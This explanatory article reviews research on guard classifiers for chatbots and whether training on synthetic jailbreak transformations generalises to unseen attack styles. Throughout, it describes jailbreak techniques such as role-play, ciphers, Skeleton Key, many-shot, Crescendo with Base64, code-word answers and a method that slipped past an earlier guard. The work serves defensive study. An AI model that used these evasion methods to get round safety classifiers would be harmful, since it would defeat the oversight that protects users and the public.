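# Generalization of guard classifiers from synthetic attack transformations to unseen attack styles

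## Guard classifiers, attack transformations and what counts as unseen

A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that scores the inputs or outputs of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and blocks those it judges harmful. Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse harmful requests, but that training often fails against a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to give help it should refuse. A guard adds a second line of defence, and it can be small and quick to update. Ming, Chen and colleagues report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells a guard with only 1.7 billion parameters and can adapt it to a new kind of attack within 24 hours.

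Many jailbreaks take a familiar harmful request and change its form, for instance by translating it or presenting it as a story character's dialogue. A transformation is a rewriting that changes a request's form but keeps what it asks for, and the result is a disguised request. Developers cannot wait for attackers to supply examples of every disguise, so they use a model or a program to generate them and add them to the guard's training set. This practice is called synthetic augmentation. It is unclear whether a guard trained this way recognises harm in a disguise that its training set lacked.

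### From prompt to verdict

An input classifier is a guard that reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier is one that reads the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic that combines the two. Each is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow task. The output classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input classifier with one that reads the prompt and answer together. Attackers had been getting the model to answer in code words, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", and such an answer looks harmless without the prompt.

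Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of text. Probes need almost no extra computation, because the language model computes the activations anyway. They are also easy to analyze, and much of the evidence about what guards learn comes from them. That evidence may not carry over to fine-tuned guards, because fine-tuning can change a guard's own activations, whereas a probe is trained on fixed ones.

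All these designs end in a number, and the guard blocks when the number reaches a threshold.

### Making the training data

Anthropic withholds some details of its pipeline for security reasons. Ming and colleagues describe Sangfor's pipeline more fully, and its general structure is common.

It begins with seeds: plain requests, some harmful and some harmless, that already carry a label. Sangfor draws them from an in-house pool that spans ten categories of harm, whereas Anthropic has a model write them from a list of rules about permitted and restricted content. When Sangfor's security staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, they supply a description of it and at least 30 examples. A language model boils these down to a set of rewriting rules, or operators. For a technique that puts requests into classical Chinese, the operators cover archaic vocabulary, the use of particles and the restructuring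 of sentences. The generator then picks a seed s and applies a chain of k operators to it:

x = oₖ(… o₂(o₁(s)) …), with label(x) = label(s)

So x inherits its label from the seed and doesn't need to be labeled separately. This assumes that the operators change only the form of a request, but a loose rewriting can make a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful. Sangfor therefore uses a checking agent, also built on a language model, to compare each example with a description of the technique and send back those that fail for another attempt.

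The training set needs harmless examples in the same styles as the harmful ones. If every classical-Chinese prompt were harmful, a guard could label those prompts correctly just by flagging classical Chinese. Sangfor applies the same operators to harmless seeds and requires that 20 to 30% of the harmless examples be near misses, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One round yields about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless.

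Before training, the current guard classifies each example eight times. Sangfor keeps every example that the guard misclassifies or classifies inconsistently, along with a fraction of the easy ones. It then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on these and on everything kept from earlier rounds. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of this method, in which a model writes imitations of a few observed jailbreaks.

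### Four families of disguise

An attack family is a group of transformations that work in the same way. Four families recur in the literature. Here each disguises the harmless request "How do I remove a coffee stain?"

- Paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the language and the plain manner: "What gets spilled coffee out of fabric?"
- Role-play framing wraps the request in a scene: "You are the head laundress of a grand hotel in 1925. A nervous new maid shows you a tablecloth with coffee on it. Tell her, in character, what to do."
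- Translation moves it into another language: "Comment enlever une tache de café ?"
- A cipher replaces the characters by a rule that the reader has to undo, in this case by moving each letter three places along the alphabet: "Krz gr L uhpryh d friihh vwdlq?"

The families differ in how much of the original request a guard can still recognise. The word "coffee" survives the paraphrase and the role-play, so a guard that had merely memorised suspicious words would often still flag them. The French version keeps the meaning in words that the guard's base model probably met in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The cipher leaves no recognisable words, so a guard that cannot decode it cannot tell what is being requested, whatever it may have learned about harm. A poor result on ciphers can therefore reflect a failure to decode the text even if the guard would have recognised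 the same request as harmful in plain English.

The borders between families are also somewhat arbitrary. Classical-Chinese rewriting could count as paraphrase or as translation, and attackers combine transformations. Two researchers could therefore run the same prompts against the same guard and report different kinds of test, one on a new variant of an existing family and the other on a new family.

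### Recall, threshold and generalization gap

Recall is the share of harmful items that a guard flags. For one family F it is

R(F) = P(score ≥ τ | harmful request disguised by F)

where τ is the threshold. The figure means little unless τ is known, since a guard that blocks everything has a recall of 100% on every family. The usual remedy is a cap on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the guard flags. With a cap of α, the researcher takes the lowest τ at which P(score ≥ τ | harmless request) ≤ α. Cunningham and colleagues set their cap at 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of queries that people sent to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds with the highest recall under several caps at once, one of which allowed the system to flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries.

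Developers then have to use the same τ for every family. Tuning it separately for a held-out family (one they kept out of training to use as a test) would use knowledge that nobody has when a new attack arrives. The generalization gap is recall on the families seen in training minus recall on the held-out families, both measured at τ.

The following numbers are invented. Developers train a guard on paraphrase, role-play and translation, then test it on 300 new harmful prompts from each of those families and 100 prompts in a cipher they held out of training.

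| Family | In training | Prompts | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | yes | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Role-play | yes | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| Translation | yes | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Cipher | no | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All prompts | | 1,000 | 907 | 90.7% |

Recall on the three seen families together is 867 out of 900, or 96.3%, so the gap is 56.3 points. The pooled figure of 90.7% hides nearly all of this gap. It also depends on the mix of prompts. With 300 ciphered prompts instead of 100, the same guard would have a pooled recall of about 82%, but the gap would be the same. Sampling error is a minor concern here, since 100 prompts are enough to estimate the 40% to within roughly ten points either way. The larger weakness is that the developers in this invented example held out only one family. Recall on another family might have been 90%, and testing more ciphered prompts would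 not reveal that.

Recall and the gap can still mislead, because the false-positive cap usually applies to ordinary traffic, which contains few disguised requests. For example, before Sangfor's guard was trained on role-play, it flagged 97.38% of harmful role-play prompts but also 66.87% of harmless ones. A test on family F therefore needs to report the false-positive rate on harmless requests disguised by F alongside R(F).

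Two other measures are common. AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Because it does not depend on the threshold, it can be misleading for a new attack family. A guard may score every harmful ciphered prompt above every harmless one but still score them all far below τ, which gives a perfect AUC with zero recall. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer past all defences. It depends on the chatbot as well as the guard, because an attack also fails when the chatbot itself refuses or cannot interpret the disguised prompt.

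### Degrees of novelty in form

Researchers call test prompts "unseen" in very different situations. In the mildest, the request is new but the transformation is known, because the developer splits one body of data at random into training and test sets. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports a result of this sort for a small network trained on the activations of a Llama model to classify prompts by form (direct or disguised) and intent (harmless or harmful). The data came from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial rewrites of harmless and harmful requests. The network achieved a strong AUC of 0.98 for intent on the collection's test set, but the transformations in that set come from the same collection as those in training.

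Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that splits like this overstate generalization. Prompts from one dataset share formatting quirks, and many datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the dataset. Evaluators should therefore hold out datasets as well as attack types, since a test can exclude a whole type of attack from training and still draw its training and test prompts from the same datasets.

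A new variant of a known attack family is a step further from the training data. In Peng and colleagues' test, for example, the guard may train on requests written in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes and then be tested on requests in Morse code.

A new attack family is even further from the training data. The standard design leaves out one family at a time, trains on the others and tests on the missing one. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this design to prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and keeps the missing family out of both the training and validation data. This matters because developers use validation data to choose thresholds and decide when to stop training.

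Sangfor's successive updates served as an unplanned test on a new attack family. Ming and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. On requests hidden in mathematical symbols, the original guard scored 57.95. Five rounds of training on other threats, including classical Chinese and role-play, raised the score to 68.67, and a round on the symbols themselves raised it to 97.00. Training on other threats helped, but much less than training on the symbols. Because F1 combines two kinds of error, it is unclear from these scores how much of the improvement was in recall.

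An adaptive attack is developed against a particular guard by watching what gets through and adjusting. Its disguise need not be new. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got past Anthropic's first-generation guard by scattering a question across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to put it back together. Adaptive attacks differ from held-out families in how they are selected, because the attacker keeps only the attempts that worked, whereas a held-out family is a more or less arbitrary sample of what the guard has not seen. Fomin treats resistance to adaptive attack and robustness to a change in the data as separate axes, which seems right because good recall on held-out families does not guarantee any minimum performance against a determined attacker.

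### Novelty in the kind of harm

A request can also ask for something new in an ordinary form. Sangfor encountered this with two topics its guard had never trained on, gambling and misinformation about territorial sovereignty. On the territorial misinformation, the original guard had an F1 of 21.56. A round of training on classical-Chinese disguises raised it only to 24.62, while a round on the topic itself raised it to 98.98.

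A new form and a new harm may even lead to opposite errors. With the new form, role-play, the guard flagged far too much. With the new harm, gambling, it caught only 42.58% of the harmful items and flagged 17.79% of the harmless ones. Two scenarios are too few to establish a rule, but they show why a test on a held-out family should keep the kinds of harm the same in training and test. If form and harm change at once, nobody can tell which change caused the failure.

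### Three hypotheses about what the guard learns

On the list hypothesis, the guard learns a list of disguises, meaning surface features that went with the harmful label in training, such as typical role-play openings or telltale words. It cannot recognize attacks that lack those features. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then had a model replace the harmful part of each harmful request while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these now harmless requests, depending on the model and the dataset. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified between 83% and 100% of those tested as harmless, which indicates that they had relied mostly on phrasing.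 However, the harmful and harmless training requests came from different sources, and nothing stopped the probes from using phrasing as a clue. Sangfor's disguised harmless examples are meant to remove that clue.

The augmentation hypothesis is more hopeful. If the same harmful request appears in twenty forms, and each form also appears with harmless content, then form no longer predicts the label and the guard has to learn what the harmful examples share. The variety of the transformations should therefore matter more than their number. Ming and colleagues take a similar position. Their final guard achieved F1 scores between 92 and 97 on attacks they reproduced from other researchers' published work, and they conclude that it had learned each technique rather than the surface features of Sangfor's own traffic. But those attacks were versions of techniques the guard had trained on, so the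 results show transfer to new variants but don't test transfer to new attack families.

According to the pretraining hypothesis, the base model learns a concept of harm during pretraining, and the guard's training only attaches a label to it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave an early version in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They fed activations from the early layers of language models to very simple classifiers, which separated harmful from normal inputs with over 95% accuracy, even in base models with no safety training. However, the harmful inputs came from existing datasets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the classifiers may have picked up differences in writing style rather than harm.

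Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a better case in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. When a model wrongly answered harmful requests, its internal state at the last token of the instruction was closer to its state on harmful requests it had refused than to its state on harmless ones. Latent Guard, which uses this signal to detect harmful requests, matched or beat Meta's dedicated guard, Llama Guard 3, on the jailbreaks they tested.

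That signal has since performed poorly on rewritten prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested it in 15 models on harmful and harmless requests with new wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers. In every model, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in a prompt ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard. Pretrained models do seem to contain a signal that tracks harm, but on this evidence it is hardly more robust than cues from the prompt's wording. Fine-tuning a whole guard might strengthen the signal, but a test of fixed activations can't show whether it does.

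The hypotheses make different predictions on three points.

| Hypothesis | Recall on unseen families | Flags on disguised harmless requests | Training on undisguised requests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of disguises | Falls sharply, and further the less the new family resembles the old ones | Many in disguises that training linked with harm | Low recall on all disguises that hide the familiar wording |
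| Augmentation teaches the concept | Close to recall on seen families, and better the more varied the training | Few, in old and new disguises alike | Clearly worse than training with augmentation |
| Concept from pretraining | Close to recall on seen families wherever the base model can read the disguise | Few, in old and new disguises alike | About as good as training with augmentation |

The augmentation and pretraining hypotheses do not differ on the first two points, so a small generalization gap is consistent with both. Distinguishing them requires the comparison with a guard trained on undisguised requests, which must use the same base model, harms and cap on false positives.

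The list hypothesis is unclear on the second point. A guard trained on harmless requests in every disguise used in training cannot succeed by flagging the disguise, but it could still learn a separate set of warning signs for each one. It would then make few mistakes on harmless requests in those disguises but behave unpredictably on harmless requests in new ones, so the held-out family should include harmless requests too.

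Low recall on a cipher that the base model cannot decode is consistent with all three hypotheses. So a result like the 40% in the invented example would support the list hypothesis only if the researchers had first confirmed that the base model could decode the cipher.

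## Earlier tests on distorted images and human-written attacks

Researchers tested classifiers on transformations kept out of training well before chatbots had guards. Much of this work was on image recognition, where the equivalent of disguising an attack is applying a distortion such as blur or noise, which changes how a picture looks but not what it shows. Images are convenient because a program can apply any distortion at any strength, and the correct label usually stays the same. The later experiments on text are closer to what guards do but harder to interpret.

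### Training on distorted images

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. They trained some networks on one kind of distortion, some on two kinds, and two other networks on every kind but one. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

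Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin, but the skill rarely carried over to others. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions hardly helped. Networks trained on all distortions but one reached high accuracy on those they had seen but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

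If guards behaved like this, the list hypothesis would hold in an extreme form, and a guard could do well on eight attack families but be almost useless on a ninth that a person would consider a minor variation. However, the comparison is probably too pessimistic, because these networks started from random weights, while a guard starts from a pretrained language model.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better transfer from a similar kind of training. They fine-tuned a network that could already recognise ordinary photographs, adding random noise to half of the images in each batch. The network then matched the previous best result on ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark with 15 kinds of distortion. The strength of the noise was crucial, and Rusak and colleagues note that the 2018 experiments had used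 far stronger noise. By analogy, training a guard on a mix of plain and lightly rewritten requests might work better than training it on heavily disguised ones.

### Similarity between training and test transformations

A benchmark like ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on distortions they have not trained on, so researchers remove the test distortions from the training data. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this may not be enough. Networks trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a picture did well on motion blur, although no training image had been blurred, because the overlaid copies look like blur.

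To measure such resemblance, they took a network h that had trained without the augmentations under study and recorded how far a transformation t moves its internal activations, averaged over many images x:

f(t) = average of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

The distance between a set of training transformations A and a test distortion C is then the distance from C to the closest member of A:

d(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

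Mintun and colleagues trained a model with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic transformations and tested each model on 15 distortions. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the distortions. Across all 15, it ranged from 0.27 for brightness changes to 0.90 for impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels over the picture.

The average distance between the two sets predicted error poorly. Error depended more on whether the training data contained anything close to the test distortion, even if it was rare. In one experiment, the training images had either impulse noise or motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had it. This gives a reason to favour broad augmentation other than the augmentation hypothesis. A varied training set may help because it is more likely to include something close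 to the test distortion, even if the network has not learned to ignore distortion in general. If so, variety would do little against a distortion that is far from everything in the training set.

A second experiment supports this. The researchers built a new benchmark from ten distortions that were very different from those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a network trained without special augmentation had about the same error on both benchmarks (58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one). Every augmentation method they tested had a higher error on the new benchmark. A method that adds noise to small patches of the image had an error of 49.3% on ImageNet-C but 56.6% on the new distortions, so it lost almost all of its advantage. AugMix, which chains and blends several transformations, had a similar error on ImageNet-C (49.2%) but kept more of its advantage on the new benchmark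 (52.4%). The error of a refined version of Rusak and colleagues' noise training rose from 48.8% to 53.9%.

The exact numbers depend heavily on which distortions the benchmark includes. Without two of the ten, the patch-noise method would have lost almost all of its advantage. Mintun and colleagues therefore suggest treating the transformations themselves as a tiny dataset, split into training, validation and test sets. By the same reasoning, a guard study with thousands of prompts from four attack families has a sample of only four families. Going by their results, recall on a held-out family should also depend on how closely it resembles the nearest family in training, so a developer could get a flattering result just by holding out a family similar to the others.

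Web-scale training has since made it harder to say what counts as unseen. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests generalization in models trained on web images, because the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. They designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, whereas in 2018 people did better than networks on nearly every distortion the networks had not trained on.

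Similarly, guards' base models were trained on web text, which contains translations, role-play and probably many common ciphers. An attack family that a developer holds out of the guard's training may therefore still be familiar to the base model. A newly invented cipher would be less familiar.

### Narrow and varied edits to text

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, ran a comparable test on text. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The training data contained pairs of examples in which a person had changed the correct label with a small edit, such as replacing "eating" with "drinking". These edits change the meaning, so they are more like the near misses in a guard's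 training set than like disguises.

Joshi and He sorted the edits into six types, trained the language model RoBERTa on one type at a time and tested it on all six. Each training set had 1,400 examples, as did a comparison set of unedited examples. Training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on new insertions, against 74.9% for the comparison set. But on edits that added or removed a negation, which the model had not seen in training, accuracy was only 55.0%, lower than the 69.3% from training on unedited examples.

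They argue that when two examples differ only in an inserted phrase, everything else in them appears with both labels, so the classifier learns to disregard the rest, including features that matter in other examples. They prove for a simple linear model that augmentation increases the error if the edits cover a small enough part of the relevant features.

Training on phrase replacements, however, a broad type that overlaps with others, improved accuracy on three of the five remaining types. Training on single-word replacements helped with every type tested on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Edited examples made up only about 7% of that training set, which may have left the classifier enough ordinary data to keep using other cues.

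Joshi and He also varied the number of edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. As they added types, accuracy rose on a different inference dataset, whose examples were not sorted by edit type. Collecting more edited examples was less useful, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data did better. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had likewise found that edited examples had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

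For guards, this suggests that developers should add new kinds of transformation before adding more examples, and compare augmentation with an equal amount of plain data. The benefit may also shrink as base models improve. On the new dataset, the edited examples made little difference to BERT, an older model (60.2% against 59.7%), but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

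Joshi and He also found that the edits had made words such as "not" an even stronger sign of contradiction than in the original data. Accuracy on test examples that contained a negation but no contradiction fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. A guard could learn a false cue in the same way if the model that writes its harmless examples often adds a reassuring phrase.

### Imitating human attackers

Human attackers try whatever might work rather than keeping to a list of edit types, and paying people to write attacks is expensive. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could generate more attacks from a limited number of human-written ones, and so protect a classifier against later human attacks.

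Their main dataset, Adversarial NLI, came from three rounds of attack. Crowd workers wrote hypotheses that fooled an inference classifier, researchers trained stronger classifiers on the results, and workers attacked again. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT-Large on ordinary inference data and then on the nearly 17,000 attacks in the first round's training set. They also fine-tuned a generator, T5, on the same attacks to imitate the workers' hypotheses, given a premise and the intended label. They then trained BERT-Large on the imitations and tested it on all three rounds. Neither model was trained on data from rounds two or three. T5 was about as good as BERT-Large at the inference task, so a gain would be hard to attribute to knowledge transferred from a more capable model.

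In a second version of the generator, a small classifier steers each word choice towards the intended label. The comparison methods included TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which substitute words in existing attacks, and CT-GAN, which generates new text from the premise. The researchers also trained both their generators on ordinary inference data instead of attacks.

| Data added after training on round 1 | Accuracy on round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
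|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Direct imitations of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Steered imitations of round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitations of ordinary data | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Steered imitations of ordinary data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |

The imitations raised the classifier's accuracy on the later rounds by 7 to 11 points, from chance or below (chance is 33% with three labels) to around 40%. Most of the later attacks still fooled it.

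Four of the five comparison methods lowered scores on the first two rounds and made little difference on the third. The exception was steered imitation of ordinary data, which lowered the score on round 1 but added about one point on round 2 and four on round 3. The results for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are poor evidence that word substitution teaches nothing that transfers, because training on TextFooler's output damaged the classifier in general. That classifier also scored just 13% and 7% on two sets of ordinary inference examples, far below guessing. Bad labels may be partly to blame, since only 51% of a sample of TextFooler's examples had the right label, but they can't be the whole explanation. The figure for the direct imitations was even lower, at 39%, and those helped. In the most informative comparison, the steered generator trained on human attacks led to scores of 43.4% and 39.9%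 on the later rounds, while the one trained on ordinary data left the classifier near chance.

The second task, detecting hate speech, is closer to what a guard classifier does, but the evidence for transfer on this task is weak. Direct imitation raised AUC on the current round from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered it by 0.01 on each of the next two rounds. Steered imitation raised AUC by 0.02 on both of those later rounds, with standard errors about as large as the gains.

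With steered imitations, accuracy also fell on the two sets of ordinary inference examples, from 82% to 75% and from 77% to 66%. In a guard, this loss could mean more false positives or, if the false positive rate is capped, lower recall. The direct method needed about 1,000 human attacks before it helped on both later rounds. Sangfor's pipeline can start from 30, though it also uses a description of the technique.

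Sinha and colleagues had no guarantee that later attacks would resemble earlier ones. They hypothesize that the attacks share a generating process, since workers wrote them under the same crowd-sourcing method, and that a generator trained on one round captures part of this process. If so, imitating known jailbreaks should help against the next ones from the same community, whose members copy and adapt each other's techniques. It should help less against attacks with a different origin, such as an automated search.

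The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Overall similarity to the later attacks did not explain which training data helped. TextFooler's examples resembled round two more closely than the direct imitations did, but were less useful. This seems to conflict with Mintun and colleagues' finding, but the similarity score compared whole collections of text, like the average distance that had also failed as an explanation for images. Sinha and colleagues did not report the distance from each later attack to its nearest training example. The steered generator also worked largely by recombining phrases. For example, it combined an attack about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce a claim about population growth in Crystal Mountain. That looks more like producing examples close to known attacks than like learning how people invent new ones.

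*Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) reports a related limit for toxicity classifiers. Attack generators mostly produced variations on known types of harm, and even the best method found a successful attack of an unseen type only 5% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would respond to the retrained classifier. In their test, however, the later attacks had already been written by workers targeting other models. The retraining made these attacks less effective, but the test did not measure whether new ones became harder to find. In the earlier *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), human contractors used software tools to attack a different text classifier after it was retrained. Retraining did make that classifier more robust, but the contractors tended to produce borderline or ambiguous examples, particularly against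 the more robust versions, which made it harder to say whether the classifier had made a mistake.

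## The Rapid Response benchmark and new variants of known attacks

Sinha and colleagues needed about 1,000 human-written attacks to imitate, but Peng and colleagues tried to protect a guard by imitating a single example of each attack. They published the experiment in November 2024. By then, attackers had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release. Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly retrain the guard on each one, rather than look for a defence that never fails. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, tests the retrained guard on more attacks of the same kind and on altered versions of them.

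### Six strategies and their variants

The benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies. Peng and colleagues drew three separate sets of 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection and ran every strategy on each set. They used one set for training examples, one to test the guard on the variants it had trained on, and one to test it on new variants.

| Strategy | Variant in training | New variant in the test |
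|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works | Also translates or misspells some words and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a half-finished table or Python script | Hides it in a half-finished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the chatbot to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin its answer by agreeing |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
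| Crescendo | Moves towards the harmful request over several turns of conversation | Also encodes the user's messages in leetspeak (digits for similar-looking letters) or Base64 (a standard encoding for computer data) |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes (a number for each character) | Uses Morse code |

Some of these changes are much larger than others. The new Skeleton Key prompts add one instruction to an attack the guard has already seen, whereas Morse code replaces all the visible text.

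Some variants also resemble attacks in the guard's training data. The guard trained on ReNeLLM attacks, whose edits include those that distinguish the new PAIR prompts (translated words, misspellings and random characters). It had also trained on ASCII codes before it was tested on Base64 in the Crescendo test. In Mintun and colleagues' image experiments, error depended on whether the training data contained anything close to the test distortion. If guards behave similarly, this overlap between strategies would make the new variants easier to catch.

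New variants of many-shot jailbreaking are probably the easiest to catch. The original guard blocked every ordinary many-shot prompt, so Peng and colleagues added a note to each user message saying that the message was safe. If the longer prompts in the test carry the same note, a defence could catch them by recognising the note. The guard also processes at most 8,192 tokens and cuts the middle out of any longer prompt, so extra examples may hardly change its input.

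Every attack strategy in the test also supplied training examples, so the benchmark measures transfer to new variants of known attack families. Transfer to a new family can be far weaker. When Ming and colleagues trained Sangfor's guard on requests disguised in classical Chinese, its F1 on role-play attacks rose only from 84.13 to 86.82, and its F1 on requests hidden in mathematical symbols did not improve. Anthropic's later work on Constitutional Classifiers included a test on transformations withheld from training.

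### Turning one example into a thousand

Peng and colleagues generate training data with a method they call jailbreak proliferation. They give Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak and writes a new prompt that applies that strategy to the new request. Because the model might refuse, the researchers write the beginning of its answer. They make 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests.

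The imitations therefore keep the disguise roughly constant and vary the request, which is a poor match for the augmentation hypothesis because it depends on varied disguises. The harmless half of the training set consists of ordinary WildChat queries, so nearly every disguised prompt in training is labelled harmful. A guard could get most of the labels right just by recognising the disguises.

Five defences adapt to this data:

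- The fine-tuned guard is Llama Guard 2, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. It trains for one pass on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and imitations and an equal number of harmless queries.
- The regular-expression filter blocks any prompt that matches a pattern on a long list.
- The embedding classifier converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) classifies the result.
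- The few-shot guard is Llama Guard 2 without further training. For each new prompt, it receives the five most similar jailbreaks or imitations as examples.
- The defence prompt is a short text, added to the end of the user's message, that reminds the chatbot of its principles.

The researchers placed these defences around three chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All three are old, which matters mostly for the encoded attacks because newer chatbots can probably read more codes. Another Llama model judged whether an attack had produced a harmful answer.

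### Results after a single example

With one example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced attack success by 99.6% on known variants and 93.6% on new ones, averaged across the chatbots, and beat every other defence on both. This left 0.4% of the original success rate on known variants and 6.4% on new ones, or 16 times as much.

The first figure is imprecise because it is based on very few successful attacks. Peng and colleagues left out many-shot jailbreaking for GPT-4o because it never worked, which leaves 17 pairings of strategy and chatbot with 100 requests each. Even if all 1,700 attacks had succeeded against the original system, a 99.6% reduction would leave only about seven successes. A few more or fewer would substantially change the reported 250-fold reduction. The figure for new variants is more precise because it could be based on as many as 110 successes.

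Because the chatbots stayed the same, the fall in attack success is roughly the guard's recall on attacks that used to work. A strategy that seldom worked therefore has little weight in the average. Morse code could well be such a strategy, because two of the three chatbots were small and may have been unable to decode it. If so, the guard could have missed nearly all Morse attacks and still averaged close to 93.6%.

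The defence prompt sometimes did better on the new variants than on the known attacks, perhaps because some of the alterations weakened the original attack.

Peng and colleagues then varied the number of imitations, again with one example per strategy. The average attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard fell from 12% with no imitations to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. When there were no imitations, the researchers repeated the observed examples until the training set was just as large, so the improvement must come from the variety in the imitations and not from extra training.

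However, the average covers known and new variants together, so it does not measure how much the imitations helped on the new ones. The imitations also pair the same disguise with many harmful requests, whereas repeated copies of an example pair it with only one. This could teach the guard to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm, whatever the request. If so, the imitations would improve recall without making the guard better at recognising harmful requests.

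### A fine-tuned guard against a list of patterns

A regular expression describes a pattern for a program to search for in text, such as "at least twenty numbers in a row". Peng and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write one for every jailbreak and every imitation. It had up to five attempts to write a pattern that matched the jailbreak but no prompt in a fixed harmless set. They instructed it to write patterns that would generalise to similar jailbreaks, but the finished filter is still a long list of surface features, which makes it a literal case of the list hypothesis.

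With just one example per strategy, the list reduced the success rate of known variants more than 15-fold. Its performance fell much more than the fine-tuned guard's on the new variants, although Peng and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a chart. Imitations roughly halved the average attack success rate against the list, but reduced it ninefold against the guard.

Good results on known variants are almost no evidence that a guard recognizes harmful meaning, because a list of patterns can achieve them too. The results on new variants are more informative. If fine-tuning had taught the guard only the exact wording of its training examples, its performance should have dropped about as much as that of the regular expressions.

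That rules out a narrow version of the list hypothesis, but not a broader one. A pattern that looks for long runs of numbers will catch ASCII codes but miss Morse code. A guard that has learned to flag any text in code will catch both, whether or not it can identify the underlying request. Similarly, a guard might learn to flag requests hidden in unfinished documents, or instructions about how the chatbot should begin its answer. These are still features of the disguise, but they are too general for a regular expression to describe easily.

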